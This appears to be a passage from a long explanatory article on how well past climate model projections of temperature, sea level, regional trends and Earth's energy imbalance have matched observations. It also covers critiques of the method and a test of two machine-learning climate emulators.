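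The two-layer model also explains why the ratio of warming to forcing is useful. While the deep ocean is still cold, surface warming is roughly F / (λ + γ), where F is the forcing and both λ (heat lost to space) and γ (heat lost to the deep ocean) are set by the model's physics. As long as forcing changes slowly, faster emissions raise warming and forcing in the same proportion, so the ratio stays the same. Hausfather and colleagues left out volcanoes and the sun because temperature does not respond in the same proportion to sudden changes in forcing.

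They called a projection consistent with observations if the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between the two included zero. They also gave each projection a skill score against a baseline of no change.

| Projection | Years scored | Warming over time | Skill | Implied TCR | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manabe 1970 | 1970–2000 | consistent | 0.84 | consistent | 0.51 |
| Mitchell 1970 | 1970–2000 | consistent | 0.91 | too high | 0.41 |
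| Benson 1970 | 1970–2000 | consistent | 0.78 | consistent | 0.63 |
| Rasool and Schneider 1971 | 1971–2000 | too low | 0.19 | too low | 0.42 |
| Sawyer 1972 | 1972–2000 | consistent | 0.83 | consistent | 0.83 |
| Broecker 1975 | 1975–2010 | consistent | 0.85 | consistent | 0.72 |
| Nordhaus 1977 | 1977–2017 | too high | 0.67 | consistent | 0.79 |
| Schneider and Thompson 1981 | 1981–2017 | too high | 0.76 | consistent | 0.82 |
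| Hansen 1981, Scenario 1 | 1981–2017 | consistent | 0.93 | consistent | 0.74 |
| Hansen 1981, Scenario 2a | 1981–2017 | too low | 0.77 | consistent | 0.87 |
| Hansen 1988, Scenario A | 1988–2017 | too high | 0.38 | consistent | 0.81 |
| Hansen 1988, Scenario B | 1988–2017 | too high | 0.48 | consistent | 0.79 |
| Hansen 1988, Scenario C | 1988–2017 | too low | 0.66 | too high | 0.28 |
| IPCC 1990 | 1990–2017 | consistent | 0.63 | consistent | 0.86 |
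| Manabe and Stouffer 1993 | 1993–2017 | consistent | 0.71 | consistent | 0.87 |
| IPCC 1995 | 1995–2017 | consistent | 0.73 | consistent | 0.66 |
| IPCC 2001 | 2001–2017 | consistent | 0.81 | consistent | 0.76 |

Ten of the 17 projections were consistent with observations on warming over time, and 14 were consistent on implied TCR, which corrects for differences in forcing. The average skill score was 0.69 on both tests. The correction raised eight of the scores, lowered eight and left Sawyer's unchanged.

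### Hansen's 1988 scenarios

Hansen presented his projections to a US Senate committee in June 1988, and people have argued about them ever since. He ran one model on three scenarios. Scenario A had fast-growing emissions, and Scenario C had drastic cuts that kept forcing roughly flat after 2000. Scenario B lay between them, and his paper called it "perhaps the most plausible of the three".

From 1988 to 2017, Scenario B warmed about 54 per cent more than the world did. Its forcing had also grown 27 per cent faster than the real forcing, mostly because Hansen's group expected more methane and more halocarbons, the family of gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Dividing one by the other gives the error in warming per unit of forcing:

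1.54 / 1.27 = 1.21

The model therefore warmed about 21 per cent too much for the forcing it received. A no-change projection misses all of the observed warming, so the skill score is roughly one minus the relative error. That gives 1 − 0.21 = 0.79, the published score. Without the correction, the same calculation gives 0.46, close to the published 0.48.

Part of the remaining 21 per cent arises because the model projections use air temperature everywhere, whereas the observed records use water temperature for the oceans, which rises a little more slowly. Hausfather and colleagues put the effect on model trends at about 7 per cent, give or take 5. Correcting for this leaves Scenario B about 13 per cent too warm.

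The other two scenarios show a limit of the method. Scenario A's skill of 0.38 corresponds to warming about 62 per cent too fast, but its forcing grew 97 per cent too fast. Dividing 1.62 by 1.97 gives 0.82, so by this measure the model was 18 per cent too cool. In Scenario C it was about 70 per cent too warm. A pure measure of the model's physics would give the same answer for all three scenarios. The results differ because the ocean delays surface warming. When forcing rises very quickly, the surface falls further behind it. When forcing stops rising, the surface keeps warming for years, so the calculation divides that warming by almost no increase in forcing. Gavin Schmidt, one of the four co-authors, concedes in his post *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?* (2019) that the correction does not work well for Scenario C. It should work better for most of the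 other projections, whose forcing grew at no more than 1.3 times the observed rate.

The model behind the IPCC's 1990 projection, which critics also cite for running hot, was if anything slightly too cool. The projection showed warming about 37 per cent too fast, but it assumed forcing that grew 55 per cent too fast. The model therefore produced about 0.88 times (1.37 / 1.55) the observed warming per unit of forcing.

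### Right answers for wrong reasons

Mitchell's 1970 projection has the second-best score in the table for warming over time but one of the worst for implied TCR. Five of the 1970s models, including Mitchell's, had an implied TCR at or above the top of the observed range, probably because they left out the ocean's delaying effect on warming. Most of these models also included no gas but carbon dioxide, which made their forcing too small and offset some of the excess warming.

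In the two-layer model, leaving out the ocean term γ raises warming per unit of forcing from 1 / 1.86 to 1 / 1.13, which is 65 per cent too much. In a note included in McKitrick (2020), the economist Ross McKitrick's critique of the study, the climate researcher Nic Lewis points out that total forcing since 1970 has grown more than 50 per cent faster than forcing from carbon dioxide alone. A model that left out the ocean term and counted only carbon dioxide would warm by about 1.65 / 1.5, or 1.10 times the right amount, because the two errors would largely cancel.

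Lewis concluded that the early models' TCR must have been more than 50 per cent too high if their carbon dioxide and temperature both matched observations. The table supports this for Mitchell, whose skill of 0.41 corresponds to an error of about 59 per cent, and very nearly for Manabe. Benson and Broecker had smaller errors, of roughly 37 and 28 per cent. Most of the 1970s projections also assumed too much carbon dioxide, a third error that offset some of the missing forcing.

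Broecker's 1975 paper predicted that a natural cooling was about to turn into a natural warming, which would add to the effect of carbon dioxide. Global temperature began to climb in 1976–77. In *When climate change predictions are right for the wrong reasons* (2017), Broecker explained that he had extended two cycles, of 80 and 180 years, from an ice core drilled in northern Greenland. None of the cores that other scientists later drilled elsewhere in Greenland showed those cycles. The northern core had probably recorded changes in North Atlantic weather patterns, and he called his prediction "dumb luck". He was right that carbon dioxide would warm the world, but his reason for expecting the warming to start when it did was wrong, and comparing predicted with observed temperatures over time would never have revealed that error.

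Rasool and Schneider's model, the one conspicuous failure, was far too insensitive because it left out how the stratosphere adjusts to added carbon dioxide and how water vapour absorbs sunlight. Schneider identified the problem in 1975 and redid the calculation with Thompson in 1981, and the new version scored 0.82 on implied TCR. Sawyer's projection scored 0.83 on both tests, although Schmidt calls that result somewhat fortuitous.

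The 1981 projections seem to be the best evidence in the sample that modellers understood the warming. All three passed on implied TCR, and nobody could have produced them by extending a well-established trend, because the plateau in global temperature that had lasted since the 1940s was barely over. By the 1990s, temperature had been rising at close to 0.2 °C per decade since the 1970s, and extending that trend in a straight line might have done about as well as the IPCC projections. Comparing those later projections with a no-change baseline therefore makes them look more skilful than they were.

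### How easy it was to pass

A projection can be classed as "consistent" with observations despite a large error. Manabe's 1970 model warmed about 49 per cent too much per unit of forcing and still passed, because the interval around its skill score ran from −0.11 to 0.94. In the test of warming over time, the IPCC's 1990 projection passed with an error of 37 per cent, while Hansen's Scenario 2a from 1981 failed with an error of 23 per cent. The IPCC's projection had a wider range, which made it harder to contradict. The skill scores are a better guide than the count of 14 consistent projections out of 17, though their intervals are also wide.

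McKitrick thinks the intervals should be wider still. He argues that forcing series drift over time in a way that temperature series do not, so fitting one against the other makes the estimates look more precise than they are. He instead compared year-to-year changes in temperature with year-to-year changes in forcing. With this method, none of the later models differed significantly from observations, but the observed intervals were so wide that they included zero and negative values. He concluded that the records are too short to estimate TCR at all.

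McKitrick is right that the records are short, but his alternative could hardly detect any effect of forcing on temperature. A yearly rise in forcing of 0.04 watts per square metre warms the surface by about 0.02 °C, and Broecker notes that global temperature can change by up to about 0.3 °C from one year to the next. Almost all the information is in the slow rise of both series, which McKitrick's method removes, as he partly acknowledges. His statistical argument also leaves aside the energy balance, which gives a physical reason to expect temperature to follow forcing.

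McKitrick's other objection is stronger. Mount Pinatubo, a volcano in the Philippines, erupted in 1991 and cooled the early 1990s, which steepened the observed trend. El Niño, a recurring warming of the tropical Pacific that raises global temperature for a year or so, also affects trends over a few decades. When McKitrick removed both from one temperature record, the trend for 1988–2017 fell from 0.20 to 0.15 °C per decade. Scenario B had projected 0.28, which would be 47 per cent too much warming per unit of forcing (0.28 / 0.15 / 1.27 = 1.47). However, Scenarios B and C also included volcanic eruptions, which McKitrick left in, so he adjusted the observations but not the projections.

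He also suspects that a natural upswing contributed to the warming between the late 1970s and 2008. If so, models in which greenhouse gases caused all of that warming would have had to be too sensitive to match it. If the upswing had been large, warming should have stayed slow after it ended. Warming did slow from about 1998 to 2012, but it has since been faster than before the slowdown.

The 17 projections are not independent trials, either. One model produced three of them and another produced two. Counting each source once leaves 14, made up of eleven papers and three IPCC reports. On warming over time, nine of these passed outright and another passed on one of its two scenarios. On implied TCR, eleven passed outright and another passed on two of its three scenarios. These shares are close to those for all 17 projections, so the repeated models didn't inflate the result. The bigger problem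 is that every projection was tested against the same planet over overlapping decades. If the climate happened to warm a little faster or slower than forcing alone would have caused, all the scores shifted together.

Forcing itself is the largest uncertainty. Greenhouse gases are easy to measure, but nobody knows precisely how much aerosols have cooled the Earth. If real forcing from 1988 to 2017 grew 20 per cent more slowly than the central estimate, Scenario B's model was about 3 per cent too cool instead of 21 per cent too warm, and the IPCC's 1990 model was 29 per cent too cool. If real forcing grew 20 per cent faster, Scenario B's model was 46 per cent too warm. Hansen, Kharecha and colleagues (2026), in *Yes, 2026 is on Track to be the Hottest Year*, argue that sensitivity is high and that aerosol cooling was therefore still increasing between 1970 and 2005, which would favour slower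 growth in forcing. Comparing old projections with temperature records again will not settle the question, which will take better measurements of aerosols.

### Does correcting the inputs excuse failure?

The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. replied beneath Schmidt's post that the study had confirmed what was long obvious, that Hansen's forecasts "ran hot". He complained that temperatures had been lower than projected in both A and B, the two scenarios he considered realistic, and that modellers kept resisting simply comparing forecasts with outcomes. He did not blame Hansen for failing to foresee energy use or policy.

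Another reader answered with a comparison to smoking. A doctor tells a patient the risk of cancer from smoking no cigarettes, one pack a day or two packs a day, and the patient goes on to smoke one and a half. The patient's choice doesn't make the doctor's estimates wrong. We can still check whether risk rises with smoking at the rate the doctor gave, and implied TCR is the same kind of check.

The reply is right about what a projection is, and the correction doesn't always favour the modellers, since it took Mitchell from near the top of the table to a failure. But Pielke has a point about planning. An official who in 1988 had prepared for the temperatures of the "most plausible" scenario would have prepared for too much warming by 2017, whatever the cause of the error.

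Modellers start from emissions, calculate how much of each gas stays in the air, and convert the result into forcing. Correcting the forcing therefore also removes errors in the first two steps from the evaluation, although only the first concerns human choices. If a carbon cycle model left too much carbon dioxide in the air, that was a scientific error. Such errors matter, since some old projections had carbon dioxide about 40 parts per million too high. At today's concentrations, that adds about 0.5 watts per square metre of forcing, enough for roughly a quarter of a degree of warming. McKitrick, who rejects the study's verdict on the models, considers this overshoot its most useful finding and blames the IPCC's choice of scenarios for much of it.

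### ExxonMobil's own projections

In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes applied the same two tests to projections that the company's scientists had reported between 1977 and 2003. They reviewed 32 internal documents and 72 journal articles and found 16 projections that included both temperature and forcing. The company's scientists had built or run the models for 12 of these, usually with academic partners.

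Ten of the 16 projections were consistent with observations up to 2019 on warming over time, and 12 were consistent on implied TCR. Average skill was 0.67 on both tests, while the company's own models scored 0.72 on the first and 0.75 on the second. The average projected warming was 0.20 °C per decade, which matches the academic and government models within the uncertainty. The earliest projection, from 1977, overestimated the warming and had a skill score below zero on both tests.

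Cancelling errors appear here too. A proprietary graph that Exxon circulated among its managers in 1982 scored 0.82 on warming over time but only 0.37 on implied TCR. Error bars also affected the results. Supran and colleagues counted the 16 projections as 12 datasets because some scenarios shared a graph, and 10 of the 12 were consistent on warming over time. The other two were among the only three datasets without a stated uncertainty range.

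Two of the three researchers have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies, but anyone can repeat their calculations. The study adds less evidence about climate physics than an independent sample would, because the company's models were simple energy-balance models built on the same published science and tested against the same warming. It does show that ExxonMobil's scientists were reporting projections about as skilful as those of academics, in seven internal memos and five journal articles. In 2000 the company's chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that scientists did not understand climate change well enough to make reasonable predictions, although the company's own scientists had been making them for about 20 years.

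### The record since 2017

The tests above stop in 2017 or 2019, and the years since have been unusually hot. RealClimate's *Model-Observation Comparisons*, a page that climate scientists update each January, gives trends from 1984 to 2025. NASA's record rose by 0.23 °C per decade, against 0.35, 0.29 and 0.15 for Hansen's Scenarios A, B and C. Scenario B's trend is now about 26 per cent too high, before correction for forcing. The earlier figure of 54 per cent used a different starting year and several temperature records, which explains part of the improvement, but recent heat has clearly brought the observed trend closer to Scenario B's.

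Recent heat raises the worry that newer models warm too slowly. Modelling centres run their models on shared scenarios in coordinated rounds, and in December 2025 Hausfather compared three rounds with observations, in an analysis reprinted by Skeptical Science as *Comparing climate models with observations*. Models from about 2004 match the trend since 1970 almost exactly, and those from about 2011 warm about 10 per cent too fast. From 2011 to 2025, however, the world warmed at around 0.4 °C per decade, faster than in nearly all runs from either round. The latest round, from about 2020, includes some models that warm too much. Without them, it fits the trend since 1970, and its range still includes the 2011 to 2025 trend.

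Fifteen years is a short period, and this one began with a strong La Niña, the cool counterpart of El Niño, and ended just after a fairly strong El Niño, which would steepen any trend. In *Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly* (2026), Foster and Rahmstorf tried to remove such effects by estimating and subtracting the influence of El Niño, volcanoes and the sun. Confidence that warming has accelerated since the 1970s is below 95 per cent in the raw data but above 98 per cent in the adjusted data for all five temperature records, with the rate changing in 2013 or early 2014. Their estimates of the latest rate range from 0.34 to 0.42 °C per decade with one method and from 0.25 to 0.29 with another, so they are much surer that warming has sped up than of how much.

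Lenssen (2026), in *How robust is our accelerometer?*, considers the methods generally sound but objects that the tests ignore the uncertainty in the subtraction itself. He also examined current models over the same years, excluding those with an unlikely TCR. Their average trend rises from 0.18 °C per decade in 2000–2012 to 0.30 in 2013–2025, and their range contains the observed temperatures. These models therefore project some acceleration, although single runs vary so much that the trends for the two periods overlap.

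Changes in forcing explain a good part of the recent acceleration in warming. Foster and Rahmstorf cite estimates that human-caused forcing grew by 0.4 watts per square metre in the decade from 2000 and by 0.6 in the next. Growth sped up mainly because countries cut aerosol pollution, which has a cooling effect. Observed warming rose from 0.18 to 0.35 °C per decade over the same period. At a constant implied TCR, 50% faster growth in forcing would have raised the warming rate only to 0.27, which is also the current human-driven rate that Hausfather quotes from a 2025 study. The remaining 0.08 could come from internal variability, an underestimate of the forcing, or a climate that is more sensitive than the models simulate. Old projections that now look too slow may have used too little forcing, whereas Scenario B used too much.

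The EU's Copernicus climate service measured October 2026 at 1.75 °C above pre-industrial levels and expected the average for 2023–2026 to exceed 1.5 °C (Xinhua, *2026 virtually certain to exceed 1.5-degree Celsius warming threshold*, 2026). The World Meteorological Organization found that the 12 years through 2026 are the 12 warmest since records began around 1850 (Deccan Chronicle, *This Year Set To Be One Of Four Hottest On Record*, 2026). In late November, Baddour (*Global Temperatures Surpass 2 Degrees Above Pre-Industrial Levels for First Consecutive Week*, 2026) reported the first full week above 2 °C, and Sangomla (*Global temperatures breach 2°C*, 2026) wrote that November could become the first month at that level.

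This does not show that the models of 2004 or 2011 have failed, even though their averages do not reach 1.5 °C until about 2030. Those averages smooth out El Niño, and 2026 has had an exceptionally strong one. The years just after it will be more informative, because El Niño's temporary warming should fade, making any lasting change in the warming rate easier to detect.

Hansen's group predicted in June that 2026 would be the hottest year on record, basing the prediction on high climate sensitivity. In early November, Copernicus put the chance of matching or passing 2024 at about 20 per cent, while Hausfather (2026), in *State of the climate*, put the chance of passing it at 67 per cent, as measured by the average of six datasets. Both estimates came before the late-November heat, and the outcome was still open at the start of December. A record would only modestly support Hansen's view of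 sensitivity, since forecasters who do not share it also gave a record a fair chance.

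## Checking more than global temperature: sea level, ice, rainfall and regional trends

Old projections of global mean temperature did fairly well, but people who build sea walls, plan irrigation or prepare hospitals for heatwaves need projections of other quantities, usually for one place. If a model can only be adequate for a particular purpose, as Parker argued, its record on global temperature is not enough to show that it is adequate for these uses. Researchers have tested projections of many of these other quantities separately, with much more mixed results.

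### Sea level: a good total and a bad part

Satellites have measured sea-surface height since the early 1990s. The geologist Torbjörn Törnqvist and his colleagues compared that record with the IPCC's 1996 report, whose most likely projection was a rise of almost 8 cm over the next 30 years. The sea rose by 9 cm, according to *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on*, Tulane University's press release about their paper. The projection was therefore about 1 cm too low. A forecast of no change would have been 9 cm too low, and a forecast that continued the twentieth-century rise of roughly 1.7 mm a year would have been about 4 cm too low. The IPCC's skill score is about 0.9 against the no-change forecast and 0.75 against the continued trend.

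The projection did much worse on the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica, whose contribution it underestimated by more than 2 cm. Since the total was only about 1 cm too low, everything else must have been about 1 cm too high:

error in the total (−1 cm) = error in the ice sheets (−2 cm) + error in everything else (+1 cm)

"Everything else" is mostly seawater, which expands as it warms, and melting glaciers. Anyone who compared only the totals would have missed both errors.

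In 1990, the IPCC expected the ice sheets to have little effect on sea level over a few decades. It expected Antarctica to lower sea level slightly, because warming would bring more snow. In its next report, it still described large uncertainties in how much ice the sheets were gaining or losing. Scientists then knew little about how warm seawater can destabilise Antarctic ice from below, and Greenland's ice later flowed into the ocean faster than they had foreseen. In the press release, Plaisance (2025) puts Greenland's contribution to sea level rise at nearly 2 cm. The glaciologist Chris Stokes (2025) estimates that the two ice sheets together have added almost 2.5 cm since the 1990s, most of which the 1996 projection left out.

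The two errors are unlikely to keep cancelling. Stokes reports that the ice sheets' contribution to sea-level rise has quadrupled since the 1990s and that they now lose around 370 billion tonnes a year. About 360 billion tonnes of ice raises the sea by 1 mm, so the present loss would add roughly 3 cm over the next 30 years even if it stopped growing. A model that still left out most of this loss would project well under the actual rise, even if the rest of its projection stayed 1 cm too high.

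Törnqvist calls the match some of the best proof that scientists have understood for decades what is happening to the climate. It is good evidence that they understood why the sea would rise and roughly how fast, but poor evidence about ice sheets, the main worry for the end of the century. At a 2026 meeting of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project, which organises shared rounds of climate model runs, researchers still reported large uncertainty about whether and when the West Antarctic ice sheet will collapse (session summary in CMIP, 2026).

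### From the global sea to one harbour

Camargo, Malagón-Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A comparison between regional sea-level projections and observations*, tested the IPCC's 2013 projections, which start in 2007, against satellite measurements up to 2022. The choice of emissions path hardly matters over those years, because the projections for different paths had not yet diverged. These are the average trends, in mm per year:

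| | Projected | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| Changes in the ocean's density and currents | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| Water and ice from land | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Sum of the two parts | 3.9 | 2.5 |

The projected total again matches observations better than the projected parts do. But the observed parts add up to a third less than the observed total, so some of the observed figures must be wrong or incomplete. The ocean figure is a likely source of error because it comes from computer reconstructions of the ocean, not direct satellite measurements. We therefore can't tell from the table how much of the mismatch comes from errors in the projections.

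Maps of observed sea-level trends are much patchier than maps of projected ones. El Niño and similar swings can raise or lower the sea in one region for years, but the projections are averages of 21 models, which smooths out such swings. Camargo and colleagues tried three methods of filtering the swings out of the observations. The most effective one roughly halved the typical mismatch between observations and projections, and their 90 per cent ranges then overlapped over most of the ocean.

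That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers chose the filter that brought the observations closest to the projections. They did check that the filtered pattern was unrelated to El Niño and other known oscillations, which partly addresses this concern. But they acknowledge that fifteen or thirty years of data may be too little to separate internal variability from the response to forcing.

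A harbour engineer also needs to know whether the land is moving. *Hidden vulnerability of US Atlantic coast to sea-level rise* compared the rates of land movement in the IPCC's latest projections with satellite radar measurements at 12 tide gauges. The IPCC's rates made the projected sea-level rise too low at seven gauges and too high at one. The IPCC had estimated these rates from old tide gauge records, which miss sinking in shallow soil layers.

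Perrette and Mengel (2025), in *Relative sea level projections constrained by historical trends at tide gauge sites*, found that existing local projections often do not match past measurements at the same place. Their model, which uses the local records, narrowed the uncertainty in near-term local projections, while its global projections stayed close to the IPCC's. A report with a sound global figure could therefore still give a poor projection for a particular town.

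### Which regional trends the models reproduced

The widest survey is by Simpson, Shaw and colleagues (2025), in *Confronting Earth System Model trends with observations*. They reviewed published comparisons for 27 features of the climate. They counted a feature as a success if most models reproduced both the direction and the size of an observed trend, and as a partial success if the models got only the direction and general pattern right. Ten were successes, seven were partial successes and six were discrepancies. The other four were too uncertain to call. These are some of the features:

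| Feature | In most models | In observations | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arctic temperature | rises | rises within the models' range | success |
| Heaviest downpours, worldwide | intensify | intensify | success |
| Marine heatwaves | become more likely | become more likely | success |
| Rainfall contrast between wet and dry tropics | grows | grows more | partial |
| Air temperature well above the tropics' surface | rises | rises less | partial |
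| Arctic sea ice | shrinks | shrinks | partial |
| Temperature difference between west and east tropical Pacific | shrinks | grows | discrepancy |
| Southern Ocean since 1979 | surface warms, sea ice shrinks | surface cools slightly, sea ice grows until recent years | discrepancy |
| Humidity near the ground in dry regions | rises | does not rise | discrepancy |
| Summer heat in west-central Europe | increases | increases more | discrepancy |

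Nearly all of these comparisons used hindcasts run with the observed greenhouse gases, aerosols and volcanic eruptions, so errors in emissions scenarios had almost no effect on the results. But a few of the successes began as true projections. Models from the 1970s and 1980s showed land warming faster than ocean and the Arctic warming faster than the rest of the world, and they predicted the Arctic trend decades before anyone observed it.

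Models and observations of downpours agree when researchers combine results from the whole globe, but the agreement on size depends on how researchers measure a downpour. Agreement is less certain for single regions, and a city designing its drains needs regional figures.

The tally does not give a success rate of ten in 27, because nobody fixed the list of features in advance and, as Simpson and colleagues point out, a discrepancy is probably easier to publish than a success. Even perfect models would also fail some checks by chance. If 27 unrelated trends each had a 10 per cent chance of falling outside the models' range, we would expect two or three to do so. The verdicts also involve judgement, and some have changed. For example, early studies found the tropics widening much faster than in models, but better data removed nearly all of the difference.

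The mismatch in the tropical Pacific is harder to explain by chance. In most models, the eastern part warms more than the western part as greenhouse gases rise. Since 1979 the opposite has happened, and a strip along the equator in the east has cooled. Simpson and colleagues compared the change in the west–east temperature difference from 1979 to 2023 with 495 model runs. Only one run had a trend as large as the average observational estimate, and only 20 reached the lowest one. Many runs come from the same models, so 1 in 495 is not a probability, but internal variability would have to be very unusual to explain the gap by itself.

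This failure has wide effects because the temperature difference drives winds and rainfall across the tropics and influences storms much further away. It also complicates checks against global temperature. Across the models, runs with more warming in the eastern Pacific also have more global warming. The eastern Pacific has warmed little, and the real world has warmed more than that relationship would predict. A model that matches global temperature may therefore have too much warming in the eastern Pacific and too little elsewhere, much as the 1996 sea-level projection combined too little ice loss with too much rise from everything else.

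Models reproduce the warming of the Arctic, but they may underestimate how much faster it warms than the rest of the world. Suppose the Arctic warms by 3 °C both in a model and in reality, while the globe warms by 1.2 °C in the model and 1.0 °C in reality. The model gets the Arctic warming right, but its ratio of Arctic to global warming is 2.5 instead of 3. A study that Simpson and colleagues cite found that an earlier generation of models matched the observed loss of Arctic sea ice only in runs that warmed the globe too much. Those runs lost too little ice per degree of global warming, and the extra warming made up for it.

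### Finding the cause of a mismatch

A mismatch doesn't show which side is at fault. Simpson and colleagues list these possible causes:

- The model responds wrongly to forcing.
- The model's internal variability is too weak or too strong. If its natural swings are too small, its range of trends will be too narrow, and a normal observed trend can fall outside it.
- The modellers gave it the wrong forcing. An earlier generation of models failed to reproduce the weakening of summer storms in the northern hemisphere and the next one succeeded, possibly because its aerosol data had changed, although researchers have demonstrated this in only one model.
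- The observations are faulty.
- The researchers compared unlike things, such as a worldwide average from a model with an average over the few places that have thermometers.

Cold extremes are an example of how researchers can tell these apart. An earlier study found that the coldest night of each year on land between 30 and 60 degrees north got colder between 1990 and 2013. Models showed it getting milder, as one would expect with rapid warming in the Arctic, where much of the cold air comes from.

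The first check was whether internal variability could have produced the cooling trend. A few of 300 runs from seven models did show cooling, so it could have, though rarely. The second check used a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines measurements with a weather model. It showed slight warming instead of cooling, and this conflict between the two datasets suggested that the observations might be wrong.

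Blackport and colleagues then found that the number of weather stations had fallen in the warmer, southern part of the region. Suppose two stations in the south record −15 °C on their coldest nights and two in the north record −30 °C. The average is −22.5 °C. If one southern station closes, the average drops to −25 °C, although no place has become colder. When Blackport and colleagues corrected for the changing coverage, the station data showed weak warming, well inside the models' range. The models had been right, and adjusting them to match the original data would have made them worse.

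To test the model itself, researchers can replace its ocean with observed sea surface temperatures and run only the atmosphere and land. If a trend the model got wrong then comes out right, the fault probably lies in the simulated ocean. Such experiments link several other errors, including those in low clouds and southern hemisphere storms, to the models' wrong pattern of warming in the tropical Pacific.

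The same experiment can also show that a model matched observations by luck. In work that Chad Thackeray presented at the 2026 meeting, models that simulated their own oceans broadly agreed with the observed trends in extreme rainfall, while models given the observed sea temperatures tended to underestimate those trends. If that result holds up, errors in the simulated oceans have been helping the models match the rainfall trends.

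Researchers still don't know why models simulate the Pacific incorrectly. Many models place a false second band of tropical rain over the south-east Pacific, and Robb Jnglin Wills argued at the meeting that this band stops cooling at higher latitudes from spreading to the equator. Models with finer grids tend to have less of this error. One model, with grid boxes of about 25 km in the atmosphere and 10 km in the ocean, also produced sea temperature trends closer to the observed ones, and John Fasullo reported a similar improvement for sea level. These results are promising, but CMIP notes that only a few models have been run at such resolution so far. Finer grids also take much more computing, which leaves less for the repeated runs that researchers need to measure internal variability.

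### The energy imbalance

The sun delivers about 340 watts per square metre, averaged over the whole planet, according to *Ocean Heat Reveals Earth's Energy Imbalance* (2026), an article in the World Meteorological Organization's bulletin. In a stable climate, the Earth returns the same amount to space as reflected sunlight and heat. Greenhouse gases hold some of the heat back, and the difference between what arrives and what leaves is the energy imbalance. The imbalance is a demanding test for a model because it depends on forcing, clouds and the ocean together.

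Scientists can estimate Earth's energy imbalance by adding up the heat that has gone into the ocean, land, ice and air, about 89 per cent of which is in the ocean. *Heat stored in the Earth system 1960–2020* (2023) reports an imbalance of 0.48 watts per square metre for 1971–2020 and 0.76 for 2006–2020. Forster (2026) finds that the imbalance has more than doubled since 1976–1995. Satellite measurements of incoming and outgoing radiation also show that it has more than doubled over the past two decades.

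Climate models also show Earth's energy imbalance increasing, but by less than satellites measure. In a study published in February 2026, Seiji Yukimoto and colleagues compared 15 models with satellite data for 2001 to 2024. Live Science's *Earth's energy imbalance is much more extreme than climate models show* reports that the measured imbalance reached 1.8 watts per square metre in 2023, twice the models' estimate. In the models, Earth absorbed too little sunlight, especially from 2010 on.

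The gap is probably smaller than the 2023 figure suggests. Ko Tsuchida showed at the CMIP meeting that jumps of similar size occur in model runs, and that forcing and the switch from a long La Niña to an El Niño explain much of the observed jump. A single extreme year should be compared with the range of single runs, as Tsuchida did, rather than with a model average. The slower growth in the models over two decades is more troubling, and Simpson and colleagues had already classed the trend since 2001 as only a partial success.

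Yukimoto suspects the problem lies in how models represent clouds and aerosols. Aerosols brighten clouds by making their droplets smaller and more numerous, so the clouds reflect more sunlight. Because China and the shipping industry have cut their aerosol pollution, clouds may now reflect less than they do in the models. If that is the cause, Yukimoto expects Earth's energy imbalance to grow more slowly once aerosol levels settle. Another possibility is that warming itself is changing the clouds, which could keep increasing the imbalance, but he thinks his results contradict this explanation. Tianle Yuan, an atmospheric scientist who was not involved, called the analysis solid but wanted to see how different groups of models performed.

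The two-layer model shows why the cause matters. In that model the imbalance is F − λT, the forcing minus the extra heat lost to space. Suppose the model and the real world have both warmed by 1.4 °C, but the imbalance is 0.9 in the model and 1.2 in the real world. With λ at 1.13, the model's forcing must be 0.9 + 1.13 × 1.4, or about 2.5 watts per square metre. There are two ways to reach 1.2:

- The true forcing is 0.3 higher, perhaps because aerosols now cool less. Doubling carbon dioxide would still warm the world by about 3.1 °C in the end.
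- The true λ is about 0.91, because clouds or something else let less heat escape as the surface warms. Doubling carbon dioxide would then warm the world by about 3.8 °C.

Temperature is the same in both cases, so it cannot distinguish them on its own. The numbers are only illustrative, but the difference between 3.1 and 3.8 °C would matter a great deal to anyone planning for the next century.

The measurements could be partly wrong as well. An imbalance of 0.76 is about 0.2 per cent of the incoming sunlight, so small errors in measuring the radiation can matter, and scientists combine the satellite record with ocean measurements to limit them. *Die Beschleunigung* (von Brackel, June 2026) describes a meeting of about three dozen researchers in Bavaria at which the cloud scientist Bjorn Stevens showed the doubling and told them that something must be wrong. The ocean measurements make it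 unlikely that the whole increase is an error, but they are slow. Live Science's *Earth's energy imbalance is off the charts* reports that several of the NASA satellites are near the end of their lives and that the next-best method lags by about ten years.

### Two machine-learning models on regional trends

Rucker, Baxter and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends in an AI Emulator, ACE2*, tested two climate models built with machine learning on some of the trends that conventional models get wrong. ACE2 is a neural network that learned from the ERA5 reanalysis to predict the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead. NeuralGCM calculates large-scale air movements from physical equations and uses a neural network for smaller processes such as clouds. Neither was trained to reproduce trends over decades.

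Rucker and colleagues ran each model 37 times and calculated trends for 1981–2014, and did the same for conventional models of the atmosphere and land. All the models received observed sea surface temperatures and sea ice. A group of runs "captured" a trend if the ERA5 value lay between the group's 5th and 95th percentiles.

| Trend | Conventional models | ACE2 | NeuralGCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster warming in the Arctic | captured | captured | captured |
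| Warming high above the tropics | too strong | captured | captured |
| Hottest day of the year, Western Europe | captured | captured | captured |
| Hottest day of the year, US Midwest | too strong | missed | captured |
| Hottest day of the year, US Southwest | captured | missed | too weak |
| Drying, US Southwest | missed | missed, but closest | missed |
| Drying, southern South America | missed | captured | missed |

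Rucker and colleagues report in their detailed results that the conventional models capture heat in the US Southwest, as in the table, but they write in their summary of key points that no model does.

The warming high above the tropics is the most interesting result, because conventional models have overestimated it for years and researchers have long suspected that the models' treatment of rising moist air is the cause. Both machine-learning models learned from data how that air behaves, and did better. The Arctic result is weaker evidence, because the modellers supplied the shrinking sea ice and warming sea that go with Arctic warming. The conventional models missed the drying even when given the correct sea temperatures, so errors in their simulated oceans can't be the whole explanation. Neither machine-learning model represents soil moisture, which Rucker and colleagues suspect is one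 reason they do poorly on heat and drying over land.

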